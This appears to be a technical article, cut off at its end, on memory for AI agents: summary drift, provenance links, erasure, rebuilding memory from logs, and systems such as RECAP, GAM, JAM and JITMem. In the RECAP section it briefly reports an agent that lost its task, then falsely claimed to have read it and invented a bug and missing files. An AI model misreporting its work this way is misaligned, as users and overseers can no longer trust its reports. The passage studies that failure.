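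Ehrlich and Blackman call the summaries a derived cache, meaning that the program keeps them for speed and could regenerate them from the store. LCM preserves the original messages, but it still has rewrite depth because some summaries are made from other summaries. A "leaf" summary covers original messages and has depth one, while a "condensed" summary combines several existing summaries and has depth two or more.

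The depth of the summaries depends on how the program groups them. If every condensed summary combines ten summaries from the level below, one at depth four covers a thousand leaf summaries, with far fewer levels than a serial chain would need. If the program keeps combining its latest condensed summary with the next block of messages, the depth grows by one each time, as in an ordinary rolling summary. The only grouping rule in the published procedure is that the program picks the oldest block in the input, which would allow either method.

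The originals help only if the agent looks at them. Volt's main agent can search the store for a text pattern and get matching messages word for word. To open all the messages behind a summary, it has to start a second agent, which reads them in its own context window and reports what is relevant. The main agent then works from that report, which is one rewrite away from the originals. Ehrlich and Blackman say they can't guarantee that the agent will look up what it needs. For example, an agent whose summary contains "loves very spicy food" has no obvious reason to check the original messages.

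Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt on OOLONG, a benchmark in which a model has to classify and count items across a long text. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, both with Claude Opus 4.6. These are the developers' own figures, and they exclude tasks where the model appeared to recognise the dataset. With those tasks included, the scores were 74.3 and 72.0. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's advantage to a tool that sends each item to a model separately, outside the main agent's context. The result is therefore evidence for that tool, but provides little evidence about whether the permanent store or the links improved anything.

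### Eywa checks facts before storing them

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that stores the source first and then tries to keep unsupported statements out of derived memory. The program saves each user message unchanged. Ordinary code, without a language model, picks out exact values such as dates, amounts, version numbers and web addresses. A model then proposes facts, and the program checks each one against the message. The fact's wording must overlap enough with the message, its exact values must match, and the person or thing it describes must appear there. The fact must also preserve any negation or uncertainty in the message. The program saves facts that pass to memory with a link to the message, and drops the rest or sets them aside for repair.

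Suppose a user writes, "I might move to Lyon on 3 May", and the model proposes "The user is moving to Lyon on 5 May". This proposed fact should fail both because the date is wrong and because "might" is missing.

In one audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the wording overlapped too little with the source or because the model had invented an exact value. The audit counted only rejections, so it doesn't show how many of the other 121 facts were wrong. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to compare. "Loves very spicy food" might well pass when the source is "I like mild spicy food", because it has no exact value, shares several words with the source, has the right subject and negates nothing. Joshi also cautions that the exact-value checks don't verify the meaning of facts without such values.

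Eywa answered 90.19 per cent of the LoCoMo questions correctly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the memory and answered from it. This too is a developer's own result. Joshi doesn't report a full set of comparisons with parts of the system switched off, so the score can't be credited to the checks or the links.

A better reason to keep the original messages is that their owner can later have a more capable model write the memory again. In another of his comparisons, Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, got 69.09 per cent of the questions right using a memory it had written itself, and 79.68 per cent using one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from the same conversations. A system that kept only the first model's facts could not recover anything that model had left out.

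A link shows that a source supports a statement, not that the source is true. Joshi notes that a user may say something false, ambiguous or sarcastic. If a user jokes that they could live on ghost peppers, Eywa might record that they love ghost peppers, with an accurate link to the joke. The link still lets a person read the original and realise it was a joke.

### Finding everything that depends on one record

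A program can also follow links in reverse, from a source to the statements that rely on it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells her agent a new door code, 74200, on Monday. That day, the agent stores the code as a separate fact and also writes a daily summary. On Tuesday, it uses that summary to write a weekly profile.

If Alice says on Wednesday that she gave the wrong code, the program looks up everything that links to Monday's message and finds the summary and the fact. It then looks up everything that links to either of those and finds the profile. It repeats this until a search finds nothing new, at which point it has the full list of statements to rebuild. A text search for "74200" would miss a statement that the code ends in two zeros.

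This works only if the links are complete. In dos Santos Filho's tool, an agent can record a decision and name the messages it was based on, but the agent has to choose to do this and may overlook a source. Of the first 570 events in the log of the tool's own development, 562 were ordinary conversation turns, so at most eight were recorded decisions or tasks.

Ameur and colleagues use a stricter rule, which links a derived memory to every text in the model's input when the model wrote it. This captures every dependency on those texts, but many of the links lead to texts that had no influence. If a share *p* of all messages is removed at random, the chance that a summary written from *f* messages is linked to at least one of the missing ones is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ. When one message in a hundred is removed, that is 4 per cent for a summary of four messages and 73 per cent for a summary of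 130. The measured results were close to this. When Ameur and colleagues removed 1 per cent of messages, 3.8 per cent of derived memories were affected if the model had worked from four messages at a time, and 73.0 per cent if it had summarised whole sessions.

Links to the whole input are safer for deletion, but a reader checking one sentence would rather have links to the two or three messages that support it. A system could store both kinds.

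### When the law requires erasure

A log that never deletes anything conflicts with laws on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right to have an organisation erase data about them, with exceptions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that many systems only rank old records lower over time instead of deleting them, so some queries can still retrieve them. Even when a system deletes a record, the information can remain in a summary that a model wrote earlier.

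Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often this happens. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories and had a model summarise the key facts. They then deleted the codes from the original messages and tried to get the agent to reveal them. The agent revealed them in 21 per cent of cases with Gemma 3 12B, the same rate as with no deletion, and in 22 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The rate fell to zero after the model wrote new summaries from the cleaned messages. Deleting the affected summaries or blacking out the codes in them worked equally well. The test used only 50 histories, and it counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase. Real personal information, such as a diagnosis, is much easier to paraphrase than a random code.

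Deleting an entry also breaks the append-only rule and any hash chain. Ameur and colleagues describe the standard workaround, which is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when the entry has to be erased. The encrypted text stays in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it. If the hashes cover the encrypted text, the chain remains valid. Whether a regulator would accept this as erasure is a separate legal question.

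Destroying a message's key leaves a summary readable if the summary has its own key. Ameur and colleagues tested this on the ten LoCoMo conversations, with an attacker who had every stored file and all the remaining keys. The attacker could still recover 67 of 71 forgotten secrets, though this count may include cases where only the topic of a secret survived. In a run with a smaller model, the attacker recovered 22 of 35 secrets. That model had copied a secret's topic into derived memory 22 times, but the exact secret only 14 times.

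Their own system, Linera, computes the key to each derived memory from the keys to its sources. When the program destroys its means of computing the key to Alice's message, the summary, fact and profile made from it all become unreadable, including copies nobody knew about. The attacker then recovered none of the 71 secrets.

Alice also loses everything else in those summaries. When summaries cover whole sessions, forgetting 1 per cent of messages destroys nearly three-quarters of derived memory, so a system has to rewrite the lost memory from what remains. Ameur and colleagues found that this restored the quality of the agent's answers and took one model call for each affected session. Their model also reads the surviving memories as it rewrites, so old errors can carry over. A strict rebuild would use only the log entries that are still readable.

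Copies tend to turn up in unexpected places. A log that stores complete requests may contain Alice's message hundreds of times, once for each model call that included it. ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a widely used open-source memory program, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. arc42's *event sourcing*, a guide for software architects, recommends a drill to confirm that erased data can't be recovered from the log, the snapshots or anything computed from them.

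The program also has to work out which entries a request covers, because users say "forget my door code" without giving an entry number. *LEDGER* (2026), which tests how memory systems handle changes, compared its own system with others and found that the others' delete functions removed nothing when a request only described the fact. If Alice also mentioned her code in a message on Thursday and the program misses that message, the next rebuild will put the code back into her profile.

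## How a rebuild works, step by step

A rebuild can bring back a fact that the user wanted removed, or lose one that the old memory recorded correctly. So besides giving a model the log and asking for a summary, the program has to decide what the model should read, check what it writes, and switch to the new version without losing messages that arrive during the rebuild.

### Eight steps, with an example

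Suppose the meal-planning assistant has had five weekly sessions, and its log ends at entry 268. These entries matter here:

| No. | Date | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3 March | User | "I like mild spicy food." |
| 105 | 3 March | Memory writer | Summary: "Likes mild spicy food." |
| 142 | 10 March | User | "My sister Ana is coming on Saturday. She's vegetarian." |
| 176 | 17 March | User | "I've bought a slow cooker." |
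| 188 | 17 March | User | "On Thursdays I only have 20 minutes to cook." |
| 215 | 24 March | Agent | "Since you love very spicy food, how about a vindaloo?" |
| 231 | 24 March | User | "I'm allergic to nuts, by the way." |
| 260 | 31 March | User | "I have plenty of time on Thursdays now." |

After five updates, the old memory reads: "Loves very spicy food. Owns a slow cooker. Has 20 minutes to cook on Thursdays." It exaggerates the preference, leaves out the allergy and is out of date about Thursdays. A rebuild then goes like this:

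1. The program fixes a position in the log, here entry 268, and uses nothing after it. If the user writes again while the model is working, that message becomes entry 269 and waits until step 8. Otherwise one half of the new memory could reflect a message that the other half had missed.
2. The program selects entries and splits them into parts. It leaves out entry 105 and all other summaries, along with anything the user has asked it to erase. In entry 215 the agent was repeating the old memory, so the program marks it as the agent's words and not as evidence about the user. It splits the log between sessions, which keeps questions next to their answers. Part A covers the first two weeks and part B the other three.
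3. A model summarises each part from its entries alone, without the old memory or the summary of the other part, and gives an entry number for every statement. From part A it writes "Likes mild spicy food" (101) and "Is vegetarian" (142). From part B it writes "Has 20 minutes to cook on Thursdays" (188), "Is allergic to nuts" (231) and "Has plenty of time on Thursdays" (260). It has made a new mistake about Ana and missed the slow cooker.
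4. The program joins the two lists, and a model resolves repetitions and conflicts. The two statements about Thursdays become "Has had plenty of time to cook on Thursdays since late March". The others stay as they are.
5. The program turns the entry numbers into provenance links. It rejects any number outside the part that the model read, and links the merged statement to both 188 and 260.
6. A second model, or a person if the statement matters enough, reads each statement next to the entries it cites. "Is vegetarian" fails because entry 142 is about Ana. A model writes the statement again from that entry: "Has a vegetarian sister, Ana."
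7. The program compares the new memory with the old one. They disagree about spicy food, and entry 101 supports the new version. Only the old memory has the slow cooker, so the program follows the old link to entry 176 and a model writes a new statement from there. The old memory serves as a pointer into the log, but its wording doesn't enter the new version.
8. The program switches the agent to the new memory in a single operation and keeps the old one in case it has to go back. It then handles entry 269 and anything later as ordinary updates.

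Step 6 can't reveal omissions, because it starts from existing statements. Step 7 reveals an omission only if the old memory contains the missing information. If both versions had missed the slow cooker, the procedure would not have revealed the omission.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review of research and practice, recommends several of these steps. For indexes of source code, a builder should read from a fixed snapshot, build the index in private, and publish it all at once when finished, labelled with the version of the code it describes. For memory, the book recommends comparing the old and new versions before the switch. Each memory item should also carry the version of the summarising rule, the schema (the set of fields and item types in the memory), and a note of any source material that a policy excluded.

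Models can summarise the parts in step 3 at the same time, because no part depends on another. A rolling summary allows much less parallel work. According to *MemForest* (2026), even unlimited parallel processing would have made a build at most 1.6 times faster in its recorded runs of existing memory systems.

### Rebuilding everything, rebuilding some items, or correcting the old summary

The eight steps describe a full rebuild, in which models read the whole log again. That is wasteful if only one message has arrived since the last rebuild. A database can update a sales total by adding each new sale to the old total, without rereading earlier sales. *MemForest* points out that there is no such rule for updating text written by a model, and that all the evidence together soon becomes too much for one call to summarise accurately.

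In a partial rebuild, the program finds the items whose sources have changed, and a model writes only those items again from their sources. *MemShift* (2026) describes a compact way to find them. The program stores a key with each item, made up of the number of events in the item's sources, the version of its definition, and the agent or model that wrote it. If a source had 12 events when the model wrote the item and has 13 now, the item is out of date.

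In the example, a partial rebuild would correct the statement about Thursdays, because entry 260 is new evidence about it. It would leave "Loves very spicy food" in place, because entry 101 hasn't changed since the first summary and so the item isn't marked as out of date. The allergy would also stay missing, because no item depends on entry 231. A partial rebuild therefore keeps a memory current but leaves most existing drift in place. But a new definition or a new writer makes every affected item out of date at once, which can turn a partial rebuild into a full one.

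*MemShift* borrows the idea from build systems, which recompile only the changed parts of a software project. But a model, unlike a compiler, may write an item differently from the same sources, so some of the differences in step 7 will be due to chance. Jarmak recommends recording this variation. When comparing two ways of compacting a history, Jarmak also recommends running each several times and ignoring any difference smaller than the usual spread between runs. The same test would suit two versions of a memory.

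The remaining variant, which Lam and colleagues propose in SSGM, checks the old summary against the log and corrects it. Most of the old memory is usually right, and repairing it keeps details that a new pass could miss, such as the slow cooker. But a model that reads "Loves very spicy food" in the summary and "I like mild spicy food" in the log may decide that the log supports the stronger statement. The old summary can also influence what the model looks for. If the summary has no entry about allergies, nothing prompts the model to add one when it checks line by line.

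SSGM also has a gate for ordinary updates, which rejects any new statement that contradicts a set of protected core facts. If the exaggerated preference had got into that set, the gate would reject the accurate version. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict gate may also stop an agent from accepting a real change, such as a user's new address, and they leave open how to tell drift from a genuine update.

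| Variant | What the model works from | "Loves very spicy food" | The missing allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebuild | The whole log | Replaced | Probably found |
| Partial rebuild | New entries and the sources of changed items | Stays | Stays missing |
| Correction of the old summary | The old memory and the log | Corrected if the model notices | Added if the model looks for omissions |

### When the log is longer than the context window

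Five weekly chats fit into one context window, but a coding agent's log may contain millions of tokens. A model then has to summarise it in parts and merge the summaries. Each merge adds to the rewrite depth, as in LCM's condensed summaries.

Suppose a log has 2 million tokens and the program splits it into 250 parts of 8,000 tokens each. A model condenses each part to 1,000 tokens, so eight summaries fit into one 8,000-token merge. The 250 summaries become 32, then 4, then 1. Each fact in the final text has depth four because it was summarized once and merged three times. A log ten times as long would need only one more round of merges.

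*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) gives formulas for how many times a passage can be rewritten when a system merges retrieved passages before answering a question. If a model reduces *N* passages to *M* by merging one pair at a time, it can rewrite the same passage up to *N* − *M* times. Merging separate pairs in parallel limits this to log₂(*N*/*M*), rounded up. When 250 passages are reduced to one text, each passage is rewritten at most 8 times in parallel, compared with up to 249 times one pair at a time.

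The depth of four makes the result look safer than it is. In the example, each merge turns 8,000 tokens into 1,000, so the model has to drop most of what it reads, and a single remark about nuts could be lost at any of the three merges. Instructions can't remove the conflict between shortening the text and keeping every detail. The final merge prompt in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarizing long dialogues, sets a strict token limit and also tells the model to preserve all proper nouns, technical terms and factual details. If the dialogue is long enough, no summary can do both.

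Merging degrades a list of short statements less than it degrades continuous prose. A program can join two lists without a model, as in step 4, and the statements stay at depth one. Where a model has to combine statements, it can follow their links back to the log. It could write the line about Thursdays from entries 188 and 260 instead of from the two statements, which would keep that line at depth one too. But the list keeps growing, and eventually someone has to decide what to leave out.

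### Merging with source passages in view

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested whether showing the model original passages during each merge helps. The study used 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging about 133,000. Every document came with an expert-written summary. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024 and well behind current models. The program split each document into 8,000-token chunks and merged the summaries level by level.

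Ou and Lapata chose the passages in three ways. A trained extractor picked out important sentences, a keyword search used the chunk's summary as the query, or the model cited passages as it summarised and the program kept the most cited ones. At each merge, the model received either the summaries with the passages or the passages alone.

The table gives some of the results for the 70B model. To measure shared facts, another model split the generated summary and the expert's summary into single facts and checked how many facts from each appeared in the other. Source support is measured by AlignScore, an automatic score for how well the original document supports the summary.

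| What the model saw at each merge | Shared facts, court | Shared facts, books | Source support, court | Source support, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 | 76.3 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 | 79.0 | 58.5 |
| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 | 79.9 | 59.7 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 78.4 |

Using passages alone produced text that was well supported by the source but often left out what mattered. The book summaries gave too much space to casual dialogue and scene descriptions. An agent's memory built this way might be accurate in every line and still omit the nut allergy. Adding sentences to the summaries improved results by only 1.5 points on the court documents and 3.4 on the books. On SummaC, another measure of source support, this method scored slightly below ordinary merging on both collections.

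The researchers also checked by hand the claims in several summaries of one book. The book supported 72.7 per cent of the claims when the model was given earlier summaries and extracted sentences, 59.1 per cent with summaries only, and 48.8 per cent with sentences only. The first two percentages could come from summaries with only 22 claims each, which would make the difference between them three claims.

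In this design, each merge chooses its passages from those the previous level chose. If the extractor skips a sentence in the first round, later merges can't recover it, even though the original document still exists. If a rebuild has links into a permanent log, the program can avoid this by searching the whole log again at every merge. Ou and Lapata didn't test that approach, and they summarised finished documents once instead of maintaining a memory over time.

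Later papers have used this idea. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes a merging prompt with instructions to rely mainly on the chunk summaries and to use source passages to proofread, settle conflicts and keep events in order. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which answers questions by giving each document to a separate agent, also uses Ou and Lapata's method to merge the agents' findings. It describes the method as replacing intermediate summaries with source text, the version whose summaries shared fewer facts with the experts' summaries.

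### RECAP chooses original messages again for each request

Another way to handle a long history is to select from it without summarising. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, which builds a new working context from the full history when the user makes a request. RECAP divides the history into blocks, such as a user's message or a tool call with its result, and either includes a block word for word or leaves it out, so everything in the context has depth zero.

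RECAP uses attention, the weights with which a model draws on each earlier token while it produces the next one. After every turn, the program updates a running average of the attention each block received. It also records which earlier blocks a block drew on. When a request arrives, the program looks for identifiers that the request shares with each block, such as file or function names, and adds up

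log(number of blocks ÷ number of blocks that contain the identifier).

With 98 blocks and natural logarithms, a name in only one block has a weight of 4.6, and a name in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The program puts attention and overlap on a common scale and ranks the blocks by attention plus half the overlap, with small adjustments for blocks that it has never measured or that look out of date. It always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file. It then adds blocks in order of rank until it fills a budget of 10 per cent of the history, and also adds some of the blocks that the chosen ones drew on.

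At the start of one session, the agent searched the code for certain login functions. RECAP left the result out of the context for the next seven turns. Then the user doubted that the functions existed and named six of them. Those names gave the old search result the highest overlap score of all 98 blocks, and RECAP restored it word for word. A rolling summary could have brought the result back only if it had kept the function names. With Qwen3-Coder, 70 per cent of the transitions between turns brought back at least one block missing from the previous context.

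On SWE-Together, a set of 106 coding tasks with a simulated user, RECAP scored 28.5 with Qwen3-Coder, against 28.7 for summaries in the style of Codex and 24.4 for the full history. It used about three times as many tokens of history as the summaries. With gpt-oss-20b, RECAP scored 9.0, the summaries 8.1 and the full history 8.2. RECAP had a much larger advantage on coding tasks from Lost-in-Conversation, where the user reveals the requirements bit by bit, scoring 85.4 with Qwen3-Coder against 75.4 for the summaries. But the full histories in that test averaged only about 1,100 tokens, so the result has little to do with long logs. RECAP probably did well because it kept all the requirements and dropped most of the agent's earlier attempts.

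The rule that protects the user's messages is essential. When Yang and colleagues ranked blocks by attention alone, the program dropped about 37 per cent of the user's messages, even though all the protected blocks would have fit. In one such session, it kept a 215-character remark by the agent and dropped the 9,116-character task. The agent then claimed to have read the task, invented a bug in a nonexistent command, and spent about twenty steps looking for nonexistent files.

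RECAP's scores are a kind of derived memory, and they carry over from turn to turn. A block outside the context receives no attention, so its score doesn't change, and a block marked as out of date stays marked permanently. A mistaken score can therefore keep a useful block out of the context for a long time, but it can't delete the block. RECAP also doesn't produce a lasting list of facts for other sessions, so a system that needs one still needs a rebuild, which could use a similar selection in step 2.

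### What sets off a rebuild

The simplest trigger for a rebuild is a fixed interval. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, Claude summarizes the work in a project at the end of each day. This counts as a rebuild only if the model works from the original conversations and not from the previous day's summary. Jarmak, writing about code indexes, found no evidence for any particular interval and recommends basing it on measured drift and the cost of recovery. For an agent's memory, a program could check 50 random statements against the log each week and start a rebuild if more than two fail.

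Between rebuilds, the agent still needs ordinary updates. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude saves memory by topic during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. With only a nightly rebuild, that date would be missing until the next day. The day's updates build on one another, but only until the next rebuild discards them.

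A new schema is a stronger reason to rebuild. Jarmak gives the example of a service that belongs first to Priya and later to Luis. A profile with one field for the current owner contains only Luis. If someone then asks who approved a decision while Priya was in charge, the designer may add ownership dates to the schema, which a model can fill in from the log but not from the old profile. Joshi got higher scores with a memory written by a stronger model, which suggests that a new model is similarly a reason to rebuild.

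One of Jarmak's own systems rebuilds its entire derived memory whenever the schema version changes, instead of converting old items to the new format. Ordinary code copies over three append-only tables, which hold lessons, memory events and provenance events. The system regenerates everything else from the record of past work. Jarmak calls the arrangement deliberately inconvenient and has no comparative evidence that it works better than rewriting the memory step by step. The review behind the book, which covers 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner reports, found no controlled comparison of the two designs either. If a model wrote the lessons in the copied table, a mistake in one of them would survive every rebuild.

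Failures can also show that the summarising instructions need to change. In another of Jarmak's examples, an agent learns that one service still depends on an old piece of code during rollbacks, which return software to an earlier version. The summary omits this, and the agent later recommends deleting the code. To fix this, the designer changes one rule so that summaries keep such dependencies, then rebuilds from the same log. The designer then runs the task several times with each version of the summary and checks that the extra detail hasn't made the agent worse at related tasks.

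The program must process a deletion immediately instead of waiting for the end of the day. It follows the links to the affected statements and invalidates them. It must also remove the fact from the old version that step 8 keeps. Jarmak recommends testing for deleted facts separately, because an agent can complete a task successfully while a deleted fact still influences its answer.

### Why corrections by people belong in the log

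Suppose the user changes "Likes mild spicy food" to "Eats no chilli at all" on the assistant's memory page. If the program saves this edit only in the derived memory, the next rebuild will start from entry 101 and produce "Likes mild spicy food" again. The user would have to repeat the correction after every rebuild. A chain of rewritings does better here, because the edited line is part of the input for the next version.

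The program should therefore add the correction to the log as a new entry, with both the statement that the user rejected and the new wording. A rebuild then has both entry 101 and the correction, and uses the later one. If the user writes in June that they have come to love chilli, the next rebuild should use that message instead, because it is newer than the correction. Locking the corrected line would keep the new message out.

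Requests to leave something out also need an entry. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users can correct its memory summary by typing into it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the original source. Deleting remembered information doesn't delete past chats either. A system that rebuilt its memory from those chats would bring the information back unless it had logged the user's choice and applied it when selecting entries in step 2.

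Reviewers' corrections should be logged too. If a reviewer decides in step 6 that entry 142 is about Ana but doesn't record that decision, the next rebuild may list the user as vegetarian again, and someone will have to catch the same error. The reviewer could also be wrong, so the log should name the reviewer and keep the decision separate from the user's own words.

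## Building memory only when a question arrives

Even a model that rebuilds a memory carefully has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. RECAP instead waits for the request and then selects original blocks of the history. Alternatively, a program can search the log when the request arrives, and a model can read the results and write a short context for that request alone. The program discards this context afterwards. Notes may still guide the search, but the answer doesn't depend on their wording.

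Suppose the user of the meal-planning assistant asks, "What could I make for Ana on Thursday?" A search for "Ana" and "Thursday" finds entries 142, 188 and 260, and the model writes that Ana is vegetarian and that the user now has plenty of time on Thursdays. Both statements have a rewrite depth of one, as they would even after five years of sessions. But the search misses entry 231, in which the user mentions a nut allergy, because nothing in the question leads to it. The model sees only what the search returns, so a fact can be preserved in the log and still not affect the answer.

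### Details that look unimportant at first

Luo, Xu and Yang (2026), in *MemSIF*, measured how often a model misjudges what will matter later. They used LoCoMo, where each question comes with the messages that support its answer. GPT-4o first rated how much each of these messages deserved storing, seeing only the message and the two before it. In a separate rating, it also saw the question and judged how useful the message was for answering it. It rated 1,035 message-question pairs as critical, but in 430 of them (42 per cent) it had seen no clear reason to store the message without the question. For example, "I've bought a slow cooker" might seem trivial until the user asks for a recipe that needs no attention.

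Luo and colleagues then simulated a compaction on 100 questions with evidence of this kind. They ranked the evidence messages by the first rating and kept only the top two, four or eight. They used GPT-4o to count how many of 146 necessary facts were still fully recoverable, and tested whether a smaller model could answer the questions.

| What the model could use | Facts fully recoverable | Questions answered correctly |
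|---|---|---|
| All the evidence messages | 82% | 56% |
| Top two | 44% | 31% |
| Top four | 50% | 31% |
| Top eight | 51% | 40% |

The questions were chosen because their evidence looked unimportant, so the loss on ordinary questions should be smaller. A real summary can also keep a few words from every message instead of dropping whole messages.

The size of the drop is also hard to explain. LoCoMo questions have fewer than 1.5 evidence messages on average, so keeping the top eight should have removed almost nothing. Perhaps the selection drew on a larger pool of messages than the paper describes. The 42 per cent figure doesn't depend on this step, so it is the more reliable of the two results.

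### How GAM answers a question

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research*, describe a system called General Agentic Memory (GAM), which keeps the complete history along with light notes for finding things in it. The first two steps happen as the history comes in, and the others happen when someone asks a question:

1. A model writes a one-paragraph memo about the new session. It sees the earlier memos, so that it can tell who "she" is, but its instructions forbid it to add facts that appear only there. The program adds the memo to the list and leaves the older ones alone.
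2. The program stores the whole session as a page, under a short header that a model writes to place the session in context.
3. When a question arrives, a second model reads the memos and plans a search. It can search for exact words, search by meaning, or ask for a page by number.
4. The program runs the searches and returns up to five pages.
5. The model combines the relevant facts from these pages with its notes on the question so far, and lists the pages it used.
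6. The model checks whether the notes are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes a new request for the missing information and returns to step 3, by default for up to three rounds.
7. The agent that asked the question receives the finished notes.

The depth is one only if the first round is enough. In step 5 the model rewrites its notes in each round, so a fact from the first round can reach a depth of three. This is a very short serial chain that ends with the question. GAM can also send the original pages along with the notes. This raised the average F1 from 53.2 to 55.7 but increased the context from about 106 tokens to 2,380. Sending only short extracts from the pages gave 54.5 with 231 tokens.

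One test used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and mixed those passages with unrelated ones. With 448,000 tokens of text and GPT-4o-mini, GAM scored 59.8. Plain retrieval, which runs one search and gives the results to the model, scored 54.0, and the best of four systems that write memories in advance scored 31.4.

Yan and colleagues also tested GAM with parts removed, using Qwen2.5 14B. Without the memos, the average score fell from 53.2 to 48.3. With the memos but no search of the pages, it fell to 27.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from the original text, and the memos mainly helped the model find it. When a model with only half a billion parameters wrote the memos, the score was 48.8, hardly better than with no memos. When that small model did the searching instead, the score was 9.1.

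Luo and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared GAM with their own system. On LongMemEval, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GAM answered 65.5 per cent of the questions correctly and plain retrieval answered 66.2 per cent. On LoCoMo, GAM did much better than plain retrieval, with 83.0 per cent against 71.2.

### JAM trains the model that searches

A year later, much the same team revised the design as JAM, described in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026). JAM sorts the original sessions into folders by topic, and a model writes each folder's README file from the memos about its contents. Over up to 20 rounds, the searching model can open a folder, search all the files, or read one file for a particular purpose.

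JAM's larger change is to train the model that does the searching. The model first learns to imitate a stronger model's successful searches. It then practises on questions with known sources and is rewarded for the share of those sources it finds.

With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, JAM scored 52.1 on LoCoMo. Plain retrieval with the same model scored 43.4, and MemAgent, a trained memory agent with 14 billion parameters, scored 46.1. On LongMemEval, JAM answered 65.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 56.2 per cent for plain retrieval. Before training, however, JAM answered 48.8 per cent correctly, worse than both plain retrieval and giving the model the history directly. This suggests that a small model may do better with a single search until it has been trained to search in several rounds.

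Sorting the sessions into folders helps a little. When Yan and colleagues gave the same trained model the same sessions unsorted, its LoCoMo score fell to 49.1 and its average time per question rose from 13.8 to 17.1 seconds. Sorting one history took about 37,000 tokens and saved about 1,450 tokens per question, so the savings made up for the tokens spent on sorting after roughly 25 questions.

### JITMem and lessons from earlier tasks

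GAM and JAM look up facts. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to experience, where the usual method is to distil each finished task into a lesson. Its system, JITMem, instead stores the full record of what the agent saw and did. When a new task arrives, a keyword search finds records of tasks with similar descriptions. A model called the curator reads these records alongside the new task and writes a short briefing, which the agent uses once.

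In one example, two tasks led the curator to the same old record. For "put a hot potato in fridge", it wrote advice about heating the potato first, and for "put a newspaper in sofa", it wrote advice about checking the destination. A lesson written in advance would probably have covered only one of these points.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when Qwen3-8B was both the agent and the model that wrote the memory. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, and in WebShop, it has to buy a product that fits a description. ReasoningBank and SkillOS distil lessons before storing them.

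| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 47.9 | 9.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 55.7 | 11.4 |
| SkillOS, untrained | 53.1 | 13.6 |
| SkillOS, trained | 61.2 | 16.5 |
| JITMem, untrained | 60.5 | 11.7 |
| JITMem, trained | 77.4 | 32.8 |

Training is easier in this design because the effect of the curator's briefing shows up in the current task, while the value of a stored lesson may become clear only many tasks later. On τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, JITMem used GPT-5.4 without training and completed 75.6 per cent of tasks, against 71.7 per cent for ReasoningBank. That lead came entirely from the telecom tasks. On airline and retail tasks, no memory system clearly beat having no memory.

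One experiment comes close to isolating the benefit of keeping original records. Zhou and colleagues distilled each record before storage, as ReasoningBank does, and left the rest of the untrained system unchanged. Success rates fell by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points on ALFWorld, depending on the agent's model, and by 6.8 to 8.2 points on WebShop. The ALFWorld drop is about as large as the usual variation between runs, but the WebShop drop is far larger. Because each record was distilled only once, the experiment measures the harm from choosing what to keep before the question is known. It doesn't measure drift over many rewritings.

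JITMem still makes one choice in advance: it stores only the tasks that the agent's own model judges successful. Storing failures too, with labels, lowered the untrained system's success by 1.5 to 3.4 points. But a program could keep failures in the log and leave them out of the search.

### Plain search against six memory systems

Developers usually choose the baselines for their own systems, so a comparison by outsiders is useful. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain retrieval from the raw history with six systems, including mem0, that write a memory in advance. Qwen3-30B both wrote the memories and answered the questions.

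Plain retrieval scored 78.0 per cent at best on LongMemEval, compared with 64.0 for the best memory system. On BEAM-100K, another set of long conversations, the scores were 56.2 and 53.9. With an older search program, the same retrieval from single messages scored only 63.2 on LongMemEval, slightly below the best memory system. But plain retrieval stayed ahead overall when every system used the same search program and the same amount of context.

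To find out where the memory systems went wrong, Zhou and colleagues skipped the search on BEAM-100K and gave the model the right material directly. For plain retrieval, this was the messages that supported the answer, and for each memory system, it was whatever the system had made from those messages. Four of the six systems still scored well below the raw messages, which suggests that they lost information when writing the memory. MemoryBank and A-Mem came close, and MemoryBank probably did so because it stores the original exchanges alongside its summaries. With real searches, these two systems scored 21 to 22 points lower, and plain retrieval dropped by about as much.

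None of the six systems periodically rebuilds its memory from a log, so the study didn't test that approach. Its results still show that a rebuilt memory needs to outperform a good search of the same log, which takes no model calls to prepare.

### What search misses

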